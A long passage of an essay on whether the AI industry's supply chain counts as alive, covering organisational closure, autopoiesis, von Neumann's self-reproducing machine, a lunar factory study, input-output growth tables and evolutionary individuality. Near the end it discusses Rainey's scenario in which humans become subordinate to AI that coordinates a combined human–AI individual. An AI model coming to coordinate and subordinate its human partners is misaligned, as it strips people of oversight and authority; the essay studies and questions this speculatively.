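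We can check several of a datacentre's constraints in this way. Its accelerators turn electricity into computing and survive each request. Its cooling system protects the accelerators, and its technicians repair both. The technicians and their written procedures maintain each other, because the procedures guide the training of new staff and experienced technicians keep the procedures up to date. It doesn't matter here that families raised the technicians, because the definition covers only the features that let something act as a constraint, and for technicians these include the skills that the operator taught them.

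The machines are harder to include. The cooling system helps to maintain the accelerators, but the accelerators maintain the technicians only indirectly, through the wages the operator pays from what customers spend on computing. If we don't count that indirect link, the accelerators don't help to maintain anything else in the set, so they drop out, and then the cooling system does too. The datacentre's training routine would then have closure, but its machines would not.

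This result makes closure look too easy to achieve. The philosopher Justin Garson has objected that closure applies to many simple systems that don't seem to be alive. Montévil and Mossio can reply that they claim only that every organism has closure, not that everything with closure is an organism. They also attribute closure to the largest known set of mutually dependent constraints, not to smaller sets inside it. The heart and lungs maintain each other, for example, but closure belongs to the whole animal. The technicians and their procedures depend on food, medicine and electricity, whose suppliers depend on computers, so the largest set is again much wider than AI.

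But Montévil and Mossio doubt that such wide sets have closure in the strict sense. They give the example of a group in which some people hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks need each other, but what the hunters catch reaches the whole group only after the cooks have prepared it. Montévil and Mossio presume that this dependence is too indirect for strict closure, although they leave a detailed analysis for later. Trade between firms looks similar. After a lithography machine has printed a chip, other people and machines still have to etch, cut, package, ship and install it before a datacentre can use it.

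Montévil and Mossio propose a way to find the boundary between closely interdependent organisms, such as two symbiotic cells, by counting the dependencies within a growing volume of space that starts inside one cell. The count rises quickly within the cell, levels off at its edge and rises again inside the next one. One could similarly count dependencies between departments to see whether the count levels off at the edge of a firm or keeps rising through its suppliers. Montévil and Mossio illustrate the procedure only with a toy example of two simplified cells, so its use for firms remains a proposal.

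Mossio and Bich consider closure highly unlikely in systems where no living thing acts as a constraint. They don't object in principle to closure in ecosystems, or in climate systems that include organisms. The complex includes people, so their scepticism about machines doesn't settle whether it has closure.

### Systems made of communications

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem of raising people by treating them as part of society's environment rather than part of society. *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) explains his theory, which applies Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis to minds and societies. In this theory, a mind consists of thoughts that lead to further thoughts, and a society consists of communications that lead to further communications. Communication depends on people's minds, but thoughts are never part of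 it. Minds and societies influence each other through language.

Luhmann treated organisations as systems of decisions. When an AI developer's board approves a budget, managers have to decide whom to hire and which chips to buy, and these decisions require others. The firm continues as long as its decisions produce more decisions. On this theory a firm can be autopoietic, and it draws its own boundary by distinguishing its decisions from everyone else's. A supply chain fits the theory less well, because its orders and invoices are part of the economy's communications and nothing marks them off as a separate system.

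Varela had doubts about extending the term "autopoiesis" to societies. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) he argued that autopoiesis involves a spatial boundary and the production of components. A society's boundary isn't spatial, and he thought it far-fetched to describe social interactions as producing components. He suggested the broader term "autonomy" for systems that are circularly organised but don't literally make themselves.

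Luhmann's solution offers little to someone who thinks the AI complex is alive, even if we accept the replies he could make, that one decision does produce another and that a spatial boundary matters only for bodies. His solution can treat the firm as self-producing because it leaves out the chips, the power stations and the people, which are the things that need upkeep.

Zönnchen and colleagues accept Luhmann's theory but deny that technology is autopoietic under it. They classify a datacentre or a running neural network as allopoietic because outsiders build it, it relies on outside inputs and it can't reproduce its own components. They criticise several recent writers who call technology, or ChatGPT specifically, autopoietic. In their view, these writers use the word as a metaphor, since they don't show how the technology would distinguish itself from its environment and use that distinction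 in its own operations.

They do see some circularity in computing. Programs translate and build other programs, and language models now write some of the code. De Stefano (2025), in *Autopoiesis Without Life?*, similarly concludes that machine learning systems remain allopoietic because they produce outputs for others and depend on human goals, data and infrastructure. But their text can have "quasi-autopoietic effects" when it enters human communication. A model's answers might, for example, become part of the discussions that later models learn from.

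Connor and Defant also call neural networks allopoietic, but they present their own program, Minary, as a candidate for the first provably autopoietic building block in computing. Minary combines the judgements of several evaluators and corrects each one according to how far it is from the group's average. They prove that the incoming signal cancels out of these corrections, so what the system learns depends on the evaluators and not on the signal. This is a kind of closure, but the designers fix the number of evaluators and their abilities at the start. Minary regenerates a pattern of corrections but does not produce its evaluators or the computer it runs on.

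### Cooperation and conflict

*Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* summarises the view of the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann that an organism is a system whose elements cooperate to keep it stable and working. The more the elements cooperate and the less they conflict, the more of an organism the system is. This definition doesn't depend on what an organism is made of or who made its parts. The elements also don't have to inherit their traits together, so partners of different species can form an organism.

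The cells of an animal's body set a high standard for shared interests. They are normally genetic copies of one another, and *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* concludes that in a small group of such cells the members' evolutionary interests coincide completely. Employees and their company share only some interests. Both usually want the company to survive, but they disagree about pay, and an engineer can leave for a competitor. Companies limit the conflict with salaries, supervision and the threat of dismissal, while healthy tissue mostly doesn't need comparable controls. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI shows that these methods can fail, although the employees who threatened to resign cooperated very well with one another.

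A supply chain scores lower than a firm on cooperation, because its members work together on a product but bargain over the profits. The industry scores lower still, because its developers try to take each other's customers. Self-production suggests the opposite order, since a larger system makes more of what it needs. No size does well on both measures. A firm cooperates like a loosely organised organism but imports most of its parts, while the industry makes many of the parts but cooperates poorly.

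Queller and Strassmann place each group at a point on a graph of cooperation and conflict. *Contextual organismality* objects that a single point treats the group as unchanging, and recommends studying the conditions that strengthen or dissolve the group. In the dispute over Cursor, OpenAI and SpaceX went from a notice of termination to a new agreement in about three months, so their position on the graph would have depended on the date. An observer would learn more from the conditions that moved them, such as the terms OpenAI could get for its new model, than from either position.

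### Upkeep without a goal

Even if the complex did maintain itself, it might not aim to. Maturana and Varela held that autopoietic systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich disagree, because they think closure gives such systems a goal. A knife's purpose comes from its designer or user, and isn't to keep the knife in existence. An organism's activity does keep the organism in existence, so Mossio and Bich take that to be its goal. This also gives the organism a standard to meet, since it has to behave in certain ways or die.

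Their argument applies only to systems with closure, which the complex may not have. They also use "goal" in a weaker sense than the one that applies to agents. A plant's roots and leaves keep it alive whether or not anything in the plant represents staying alive as something to achieve. An agent in List's sense needs motivational states, but a circle of parts can repair one another without any. Showing that a pump helps keep a datacentre running therefore doesn't show that the datacentre wants to continue.

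Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, ties agency more closely to upkeep. He argues that organisms put their own maintenance first and capture energy for it, whereas today's AI systems pursue goals that people assign to them. He proposes energy audits of digital systems to detect any that begin to act for themselves. A datacentre uses a lot of energy, but mostly to answer customers' requests rather than to maintain itself.

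A company may maintain itself as an end or as a means to something else. Suppose the price of computing falls so far that the datacentre operator loses money on every chip it runs. If it aims above all to survive, it will cut costs, borrow and hold on as long as it can. If it aims at profit, it may sell the machines, pay its shareholders and close. Real companies do both, and shareholders sometimes vote to wind up a business that could have continued. In profitable years the operator would replace its failed chips in either case, so an investigator can't tell its aim from its maintenance records. Its choices when it could no longer both survive and pay its owners would be better evidence.

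## What a supply chain needs to reproduce itself

A system can repair itself for years without producing another like it. A datacentre operator that replaces every failed chip still has only one datacentre. Saying that the AI complex reproduces is therefore a further claim than saying it repairs itself. It could mean that people copy AI models, that a supply chain grows, or that one supply chain produces another.

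### Copies, branches and second chains

A model is easy to copy because its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are stored as a file. A developer can send a two-terabyte file to another datacentre in less than half an hour over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. But sending the copy doesn't produce any new accelerators to run it on. Copying weights belongs with programs that multiply inside computers, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, distinguish from physical replicators, whose parts have to move through space.

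A supply chain grows when its firms add capacity. TSMC, for example, has built chip factories in Arizona. Muldoon and colleagues put the investment at about 40 billion dollars, including a proposed 6.6 billion from the US government. These factories add to the supply of chips, but they depend on the same chip designers and the same maker of lithography machines as the factories in Taiwan, so they enlarge the existing chain rather than create a second one.

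A second complete chain would have its own developer, datacentres, chip factory, machine makers and power supply. The two chains would be separate only if the second could keep running and replacing its own equipment after every firm in the first had closed. The Arizona factories would fail this test as soon as they needed a new lithography machine. Muldoon and colleagues note that the chain behind a Chinese model would have different key suppliers, so a separate chain might emerge there. But it would be a copy of the first chain only if the first had produced it.

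A supply chain can reproduce even if its parts are in different places. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer who complains that much of the literature assumes a single compact machine, when a large set of cooperating units, such as a modern factory, seems far more practical.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a self-reproducing machine would need in lectures he gave in 1949, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He started from the puzzle of how living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, when machines seem bound to produce simpler ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as rules for building it.

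Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join or cut other parts. The machine has three units and a set of instructions:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
- The copier, B, duplicates descriptions.
- The controller, C, runs the other two in the right order, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts the two machines apart.
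- The description, φ, is a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building A, B and C.

When the machine reproduces, the copier first turns its description into three. The constructor uses up one as it builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller attaches another to the new machine and leaves the last with the original. The result is two machines, each (A + B + C) + φ.

The description φ covers only A, B and C, so it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. The copier duplicates φ as a pattern, without following it as instructions. Von Neumann also explained why the machine shouldn't inspect itself and copy what it finds. A machine's parts connect in every direction, so an inspector would easily lose track of which ones it had recorded, but φ is a chain that the copier can follow from one end to the other.

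If φ also describes another device, D, the machine builds D along with its own copy. So making products for customers doesn't rule out the complex reproducing itself.

Each of von Neumann's units has a rough counterpart in the complex:

| Part | Nearest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor | Chip factories, machine makers and builders | Each firm can build only some of the parts |
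| Copier | Computers that duplicate files, and staff who train others | Unwritten skills take months or years to pass on |
| Controller | Managers, production schedules and contracts | Nobody directs the whole chain |
| Description | Chip designs, process recipes, manuals and software | Rival firms hold separate pieces and keep many of them secret |

The gaps in the description may be the hardest to fill. Kuipers observed that most of a corporation's knowledge is in what its employees know and can do. If a chip factory's engineers have learned to recognise a failing process from small signs that aren't in any manual, someone who copied every file in the building would still not have complete instructions for a second factory. The firms would have to send experienced engineers to teach the new staff, so people are part of the description as well as the workforce.

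Von Neumann's machine also has an advantage over any supply chain, because its surroundings provide finished parts for free. He left out energy too, and admitted that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window" by not explaining where the parts came from. He warned that the problem could become trivial if the parts were as complicated as whole organisms, because the machine would have little left to do.

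A NASA team made the same point with an imaginary robot that stands between two conveyor belts, one carrying robots that are complete except for a fuse and the other carrying fuses. It "reproduces" by putting a fuse into each robot. Freitas and Merkle insist that this is replication, and that the mistake is to talk about replication without specifying the inputs. By their standard, a model's weights replicate when a program copies them onto a waiting server, but the server is an input that corresponds to the nearly finished robot, and the weights file corresponds to the fuse.

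### What a lunar factory would have to make

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the NASA team's 1980 design for a much harder case, a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" with mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops and assembly robots, all under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed would produce its own weight in equipment every year. If every copy did the same, nine doublings would turn one factory into 512.

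Whether this could work depends on production closure, the degree to which a system can make everything needed to build a copy of itself. The NASA team divided the problem into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can turn the materials around it into all of its own parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can direct the work. A factory with all three still takes in sunlight and soil from outside.

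The team also asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, in large enough numbers and fast enough. A factory might be able to make every kind of part but make some too slowly. If it needs ten precision motors to copy itself but can build only two a year, the copy will take at least five years, however quickly it makes everything else.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own materials. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", which include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. A factory that makes 96 per cent of its materials needs only a twenty-fifth as much cargo from Earth as one that imports everything. But its imports grow as fast as it does, so it can't grow faster than its suppliers can deliver them. If each new 100-ton copy needs four tons from Earth, the 511 copies in the example would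 need 2,044 tons, about twenty times the weight of the original seed.

Weight is also a poor measure of how much a missing part matters. A factory that imports only its microchips imports very little by weight, but none of its robots will work without them. Microchips are hard to make locally because the equipment is so much heavier than the product. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as a chip. At one chip a minute, the machine would take 24 days to produce its own weight in chips, and it would still not have made any part of another chip-making machine.

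The last few per cent of closure are also hard to reach for raw materials. Freitas and Gilbreath report that a factory using the 84 chemical elements that American industry used would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of finished equipment to reach complete closure. A design with only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. Both designs would reach 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might often be cheaper, and that a factory meant to be independent should use common materials wherever possible.

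NASA's design nonetheless aimed for full closure in materials, parts and energy. It included a seven-ton plant for making chips, according to Freitas and Merkle. The designers required less closure in information and allowed for people on Earth to operate the factory by remote control. The factory as designed could therefore be fully closed in matter and energy while people remained in charge of it.

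The study also gives a test for whether a list of parts can be completed. To make one part, a factory may need a tool that contains new kinds of part, which need further tools. The list ends only if each part adds fewer than one new part on average. Starting from 1,000 parts, an average of 0.5 gives a final list of 2,000 (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on), while an average of 0.9 gives 10,000.

No one has built the factory, and the RepRap, a 3D printer designed to copy itself, shows how far practical machines were from closure. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech part 3* calls it about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, since it makes about half its own parts and doesn't assemble them. A later plan for the Moon, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with only partial closure. Operators would land as little as 12 tons of equipment over about 20 years, run it remotely,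 and use its products to replace more and more of their imports. The plan is based on simple modelling, but it shows that closure can increase over time.

Closure is always relative to a particular product. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal, rubber and timber and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle say it had nearly complete closure for making and assembling car parts. But to reproduce the complex itself, Ford would also have needed to make its furnaces, presses, machine tools and railway.

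### Chips that make machines that make chips

Whether a chain can reproduce also depends on how much of its own output it uses up. Economists study this with input-output tables, which list what each industry consumes to make one unit of its product. Suppose a chain makes only chips and machines, and each unit of input wears out in one period. The numbers in this example are invented.

| To make one unit of | Chips used | Machines used |
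|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.1 |

To make 200 units of chips and 200 machines, the chain uses 0.2 × 200 + 0.3 × 200 = 100 units of chips and 0.4 × 200 + 0.1 × 200 = 100 machines. A chain that starts with 100 of each can therefore double its stock every period, as long as it puts all its output back into production.

A general method finds the growth rate for any such table. We look for a mix of c chips and m machines that uses up the same fraction, λ, of each product:

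0.2c + 0.3m = λc

0.4c + 0.1m = λm

Both equations hold for some positive mix only if λ² − 0.3λ − 0.1 = 0, so λ is 0.5 or −0.2. These are the table's eigenvalues, and only the largest, 0.5, matters for growth. The chain uses half a unit of inputs for each unit of output, so its output can be 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times its inputs.

If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the chain can grow. At exactly 1 it can only replace what it uses, and above 1 it shrinks. If a unit of chips needed 2.4 machines instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue would rise to exactly 1, and the chain could keep going only if nobody took anything out. The threshold is the same as in NASA's parts test, but here it shows whether the chain makes enough of each part, not whether the list of different parts comes to an end.

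In practice, some output always leaves the chain. Suppose customers buy 60 units of chips every period and the chain stays the same size. Each period it has to make 90 units of chips and 40 machines, and put 30 units of chips and all 40 machines back into production. Customers take the other two-thirds of the chips, which leaves nothing for growth. A chain that is productive enough to double may never grow if its owners prefer to sell the surplus.

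Real machines last for many periods, which would let the chain grow faster than the table implies, but factories take years to build, which would slow it down. In either case, the chain must still make more of every input than it uses.

### Adding the workers

So far the chain has needed no workers. Suppose making each unit of chips and each machine also takes one worker for the period, and 800 workers are available. Making 200 units of each product takes 400 workers, and making 400 of each takes all 800. Growth then stops, even though the chain has enough chips and machines to double again. If the workers left, production would stop too.

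This problem may not show up in the eigenvalue. If we add workers to the table as an input but don't record what they consume, the largest eigenvalue is still 0.5, because the equations treat workers as if they were made from nothing. Before trusting the result, we have to check that the table includes everything needed to supply each input, including people.

The next table adds households, which supply labour and consume food, and farms, which use machines and labour. One unit of labour is the work one worker does in a period.

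| To supply one unit of | Chips used | Machines used | Labour used | Food used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Machines | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Food | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue is now 0.8, so the enlarged system can grow by a quarter each period instead of doubling. For example, 100 units of chips, 200 machines, 1,000 units of labour and 1,000 units of food can become 125, 250, 1,250 and 1,250 in one period. The system is closed in the sense that every input is also an output, but 625 of its 1,000 workers grow food, while 375 make chips and machines.

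Even this is generous, because in the table the workforce grows as fast as the food supply. Children take about 20 years to become workers. If the population stays the same, the system can grow only by using less labour per unit of output. Robots might eventually reduce the labour in chip-making almost to zero, but the table would then need a row for robots, with the chips, machines and energy that go into them.

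Some writers cite the factories of the United States as proof that full closure is possible, since the factories as a group must have produced more of their own kind. Critics raise a related objection, that an economy includes humans and would fail if they didn't reproduce. Freitas and Merkle answer that medicine might one day end ageing, so that a population without children could run the factories indefinitely. But a workforce that never aged could only keep the existing factories running, just as the 800 workers in the example could maintain a chain of a certain size but not staff a second.

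Their other answer is that factories which produce their own structure are self-replicating even if humans control them. This is reasonable when people only give instructions, as in NASA's remotely controlled lunar factory. It is less convincing for today's chip factories, where people also install, adjust and repair the equipment. Without these people, the factory would lose part of its constructor as well as its controller.

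Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrialised nation as a self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. That fits the larger table better than the smaller one, since a nation includes households and farms. The team expected machines to take over more of the work, starting with the heavy and dangerous jobs and later including much of the planning. It thought people would probably stay involved for a long time, partly because some tasks would be hard to automate and partly because people might want to keep doing them.

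### Where the AI supply chain falls short

No single firm in the complex comes close to producing everything it needs to reproduce itself. Even if one owner bought Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the combined firm would still need ASML's 5,100 suppliers, as well as power, minerals and memory chips.

A whole supply chain does better, because some of its products help to make others, as in the first table. But its ability to duplicate itself varies greatly between links. Muldoon and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. If one of them closed, the other two would still know how to build and run datacentres. Chip design is more concentrated. By one estimate, Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for top-end AI chips. ASML is the only company at the lithography stage.

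The AI supply chain can grow even though ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML can add workshops and sell more machines, and chip factories can expand. But a second complete chain would need a second maker of these machines, with its own suppliers. An animal also has only one heart, but it can reproduce because its offspring grow their own. When the AI industry expands, the new factories still depend on ASML.

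The chain's equipment also serves other industries. Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the chips datacentres use to train AI models made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. Most of the others went into other products, whose buyers helped to pay for the factories and machines. A second AI supply chain would have to cover those costs without these buyers, or reproduce their industries too.

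The AI industry as a whole includes rival developers, cloud companies and chip designers, so it makes more of its own inputs than any one chain. It still depends on a single company, ASML, for the most advanced lithography machines, and it doesn't grow food or raise children. The smallest system that clearly passes the test in the second table is something like the world economy. That economy produces AI datacentres, but also bicycles and bread, and it would be odd to call all of this the AI industry's way of reproducing.

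### Clover, bees and viruses

One could object that this standard is too high, because nothing reproduces without some help from its surroundings. Freitas and Merkle point out that "self-replication" can mean either that a thing makes copies of itself or that it makes them without outside help. Hardly anything would qualify in the second sense, since even people need vitamin C from their food.

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" considers the objection that machines reproduce only because people make them. It answers that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way that the bee is part of the clover's.

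Butler's treatise also argues that a machine can reproduce without directly making another of its own kind. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is another butterfly. Likewise, no steam engine makes another steam engine. Different machines make the parts, and others assemble them. The treatise concedes that machines had only the "germ" of a true reproductive system, but suggests that they might develop one, as they had recently developed something like a mouth and stomach.

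This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human help alone rules out reproduction. It also suits a supply chain better than it suited a steam engine, because a chain consists of many specialised makers. But clover does more of its own reproduction than the machines do. The bee carries pollen from one flower to another, and then the clover grows the seed, which grows into a new plant. The plant supplies most of what von Neumann's machine needed, including the instructions and the means of construction. In the complex, people supply part of the construction, most of the control and some of the instructions.

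Clover doesn't have to make the bees that pollinate it, either. By the same rule, the complex doesn't have to raise its own workers, because families can do that. The second table therefore lists more than reproduction requires. An AI supply chain could reproduce with people's help if it made a second set of everything else. Chains haven't done this, because they have added datacentres and chip factories while still sharing a single maker of lithography machines. Their dependence on people is therefore not the main reason to deny that they reproduce.

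If we dropped the demand for independence, far too many things would count as reproducing. The blog post *AI is actually, literally, scientifically already alive* argues that reproduction always needs outside help, as fig trees need fig wasps. It then accepts that shoes reproduce too, because factories make more of them and designers vary them. But a shoe contributes nothing to making the next shoe, whereas new clover grows from seed that existing clover produces. The designer's files contain the instructions for making shoes, the factory does the construction, and both would work just as well if every existing shoe disappeared.

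Viruses fall somewhere between clover and shoes. A virus supplies instructions and often some enzymes, while the cell it infects supplies most of the machinery and energy. Biologists still say that viruses reproduce, so reproduction can't require a complete constructor, though it does seem to require that the thing being copied has some effect on how it is copied.

An experiment from the 1960s shows how much reproduction depends on the surroundings. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus, a strand of RNA about 4,500 units long, into a test tube. He kept it supplied with the building blocks of RNA and the enzyme that copies it. The strands no longer needed a cell, and shorter ones were copied faster. Within 70 generations, strands only 220 units long had replaced all the others. These multiplied quickly in the tube, but they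 had lost the instructions for making the virus's coat and the copying enzyme, so they couldn't survive outside the tube.

An AI model's weights are in a similar position to Spiegelman's strands. They can multiply very quickly inside a datacentre, where people have already supplied the chips, electricity and software, but they contain no working equipment for making these things. A model might contain a good deal of information about chip-making and could write instructions for it. But until someone follows those instructions with factories and machines, a thousand copies still need the same supply chain as one copy, and a thousand times as much computing if they all run at once.

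## Whether firms and AI can have descendants that inherit

Spiegelman's strands of RNA could evolve because short strands produced short copies. A firm or a supply chain could produce another and still not be an evolutionary individual if the new one didn't inherit the old one's traits.

### Why resemblance matters

In *Individuals*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018) gives a test for whether a kind of thing is a unit of selection. Things of that kind have to vary, pass on their traits when they reproduce, and differ in how successfully they reproduce. He applies the same test to genes, animals, groups, artefacts and ideas.

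Suppose 50 AI developers release their models quickly and 50 spend longer on testing. Over the next decade, each fast developer gives rise to two new firms, each slow one gives rise to one, and all the old firms close. If every new firm copies its parent, there are now 100 fast developers and 50 slow ones, so the fast share has risen from a half to two-thirds. But if the founders of each new firm toss a coin to choose their policy, the share stays at about a half, even though the fast firms had twice as many offspring.

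Most cases would fall between these two. If a new firm takes after its parent with probability p, the fast share in the next generation is

2/3 × p + 1/3 × (1 − p) = 1/2 + (2p − 1) × 1/6.

Animal breeders use the same rule. The change in a population equals the advantage of the successful parents, here 1/6, multiplied by the heritability of the trait, here 2p − 1. If new firms copy their parents 80 per cent of the time, the fast share rises to 0.6, then levels off in later generations at about 0.69, because one new firm in five abandons its parent's policy. With perfect copying, the slow developers would eventually almost disappear.

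In the example, a firm's descendants must be other firms. A developer that doubles its staff has grown but has no descendants, and if its engineers have children, only the engineers have reproduced. It is often hard to tell whether a collective has grown, its members have reproduced, or the collective itself has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, considers a herd of buffalo that grows and then splits in two. To say that only the buffalo have reproduced, we need a reason not to say that only cells reproduce when a child is born.

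### Marks of a reproducing collective

Godfrey-Smith argues that a collective can be more or less of a reproducer, depending on three features. The first is a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows, in humans to a single cell. Growth restarts from that cell, so a small mutation in it can affect the whole body. The second is reproductive specialisation. Only a few of a mammal's cells can give rise to a new animal, and only the queen and the drones reproduce in a honeybee colony. The third is the overall integration of the parts. Humans rank high on all three features, and a buffalo herd ranks low.

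A new firm usually has a kind of bottleneck. If ten people start a developer that later employs 5,000, the founders' habits can influence nearly everyone it hires. A branch office that opens with hundreds of transferred employees has much less of a bottleneck. Firms are also fairly well integrated, but they have little reproductive specialisation, because almost any engineer can leave and start a company. They resemble an oak in this respect, since it makes pollen and acorns on all its branches.

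Supply chains are weaker candidates for having descendants. Godfrey-Smith describes acacia trees that house and sometimes feed ants, which guard the tree in return. The tree and its ants don't reproduce as a unit, since each pairing forms when new ants meet a new tree. Similarly, when a new developer signs up with a datacentre operator that already buys from a chip designer, they form a new chain with no parent chain.

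Growth within a supply chain can look like reproduction. Strawberries send out runners that take root as new plants, and Godfrey-Smith thinks natural selection can act on these plants even if we call the process growth. The plants only have to vary, pass on their distinctive traits, and differ in how many new plants they produce. TSMC's factories in Arizona may have distinctive traits too, but management decides where to build next and can borrow methods from any factory, so a successful factory has no line of descendants.

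AI models fit a different category, which Godfrey-Smith calls "scaffolded reproducers". These depend on outside machinery to reproduce, as genes and viruses do. Some biologists and philosophers define reproduction more strictly. James Griesemer, for example, holds that offspring must be made partly from their parent's material. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses such as HIV plainly evolve, even though the infected cell makes the new particles and the parent virus passes on its structure without contributing any matter.

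By this standard, a model's weights can already have descendants, because developers adjust a model in different ways, keep the versions that do well and build further versions from them. But the datacentre that copies the weights doesn't become their descendant, just as a cell infected by a virus doesn't become a virus. So the firms and machines around the models don't have heredity just because the models do.

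### Three routes to a joint individual

Some biologists think that people and AI could come to reproduce together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that selection could begin to act on the combination as the two become more dependent on each other. They compare this to the rare events in which separate living things became parts of a larger one, as when single cells gave rise to animals.

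The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs of humans and AI combining. AI systems already influence whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they receive. People train AI, which then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These are good reasons to expect dependence, but people also depend on farms and electricity without forming an individual with them. The argument is incomplete without a way for the combination to have offspring.

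Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, takes up that problem. Most accounts of how new individuals arise start from lineages that were already separate. Rainey asks whether a lineage could instead produce a new component from within itself and then come to inherit it. Most things that lineages produce don't lead to this. Language and tools have changed human evolution, for example, but remain dependent on people. A few cancers have gone the other way and become lineages of their own, such as a tumour that spreads between dogs and has accumulated mutations over many generations. For AI, he distinguishes three possible routes:

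| Route | What happens to the AI | Does the human–AI combination have offspring? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI | It persists and developers update it, but it doesn't reproduce | No |
| Replicating AI | It forms its own evolving lineages, which enter partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners become reliably coupled |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass it to their children as part of the children's development | Yes |

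Today's large language models broadly fit the first route. Their developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so changes accumulate without reproduction. Such systems can alter which people do well and have children, but only the people reproduce. Rainey considers an extreme case in which institutions let people have children only if they use a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on that system, but there would still be no lineage of human–AI combinations, and so no new individual.

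On the second route, AI lineages would vary and compete, and cooperation might benefit both the AI and its human partners. Rainey compares this to symbiosis and expects that such partners would need ways to stop one from exploiting the other. On Godfrey-Smith's view, though, close partners don't necessarily reproduce as a unit. He doubts that a person and their gut bacteria do, because although we depend on these bacteria, we pick up many of them from our surroundings rather than from our parents. Human–AI partnerships would face the same difficulty if every child could choose any available AI. They would form lineages only if something kept the descendants of each pair together.

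The third route supplies that link with a rule. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives the example of copying algorithms from parents' AI devices to the devices their children receive. If the copied algorithms reflect how the parents used them, families could differ in their AI as well as their genes, and both differences could affect how many children they have. Society can impose the rule, so people and machines do not need to have evolved a way of reproducing together.

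This is the clearest of the three routes to a new individual, but current practice works against it. If a family's AI is never updated, it might be thirty years out of date by the time the children become parents. If the developer updates it, most of its behaviour comes from the developer, and families that use the same service will have much the same AI. Families could still pass on the record of their own use, such as saved preferences and past conversations. Rainey notes that parents already pass on devices and settings, but we would also need evidence that differences in what families pass on last for generations and affect how many children people have.

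In his routes, Rainey sets out what one would have to observe. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear that he isn't predicting any of this. The routes concern a combination of people and AI, which is smaller than the complex. Chip factories and power stations would support the new individual as soil supports a plant, but it wouldn't inherit them.

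### The mitochondrion's position

Rainey uses the history of the complex cell to ask what would become of the human partner. More than 1.5 billion years ago, two microbes formed an association. In his account, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes. People could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, with AI coordinating the whole. Inventing the AI wouldn't protect them, because selection on a combination doesn't depend on where its parts came from.

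Hochberg is calmer about such a change, calling it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He says that many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is reassuring about the combined system, but a person might reasonably care more about what happens to its parts.

The analogy assumes that selection already acts on human–AI combinations, so it gives no reason to expect such selection. Mitochondria also reached their position by losing genes to the nucleus, whereas people still carry all of their own genes and can have children without AI. People could lose authority over machines in other ways, but that wouldn't require a new evolutionary individual.

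A new individual would not have to be an agent either. A mitochondrion and the rest of its cell reproduce together, but that is no reason to think they share beliefs. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI combination would need to be a single thinker as well.

### Businesses that AI could copy

Rainey also applies the idea to firms. Businesses are separate organisations that vary and compete, he writes, but they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this if firms encoded their routines, knowledge and training methods in systems that others could copy. A copy could then recruit new staff and build an organisation much like the original. Market competition might favour the businesses that reproduced this way most reliably, which would tend to select and keep employees who followed the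 AI's procedures.

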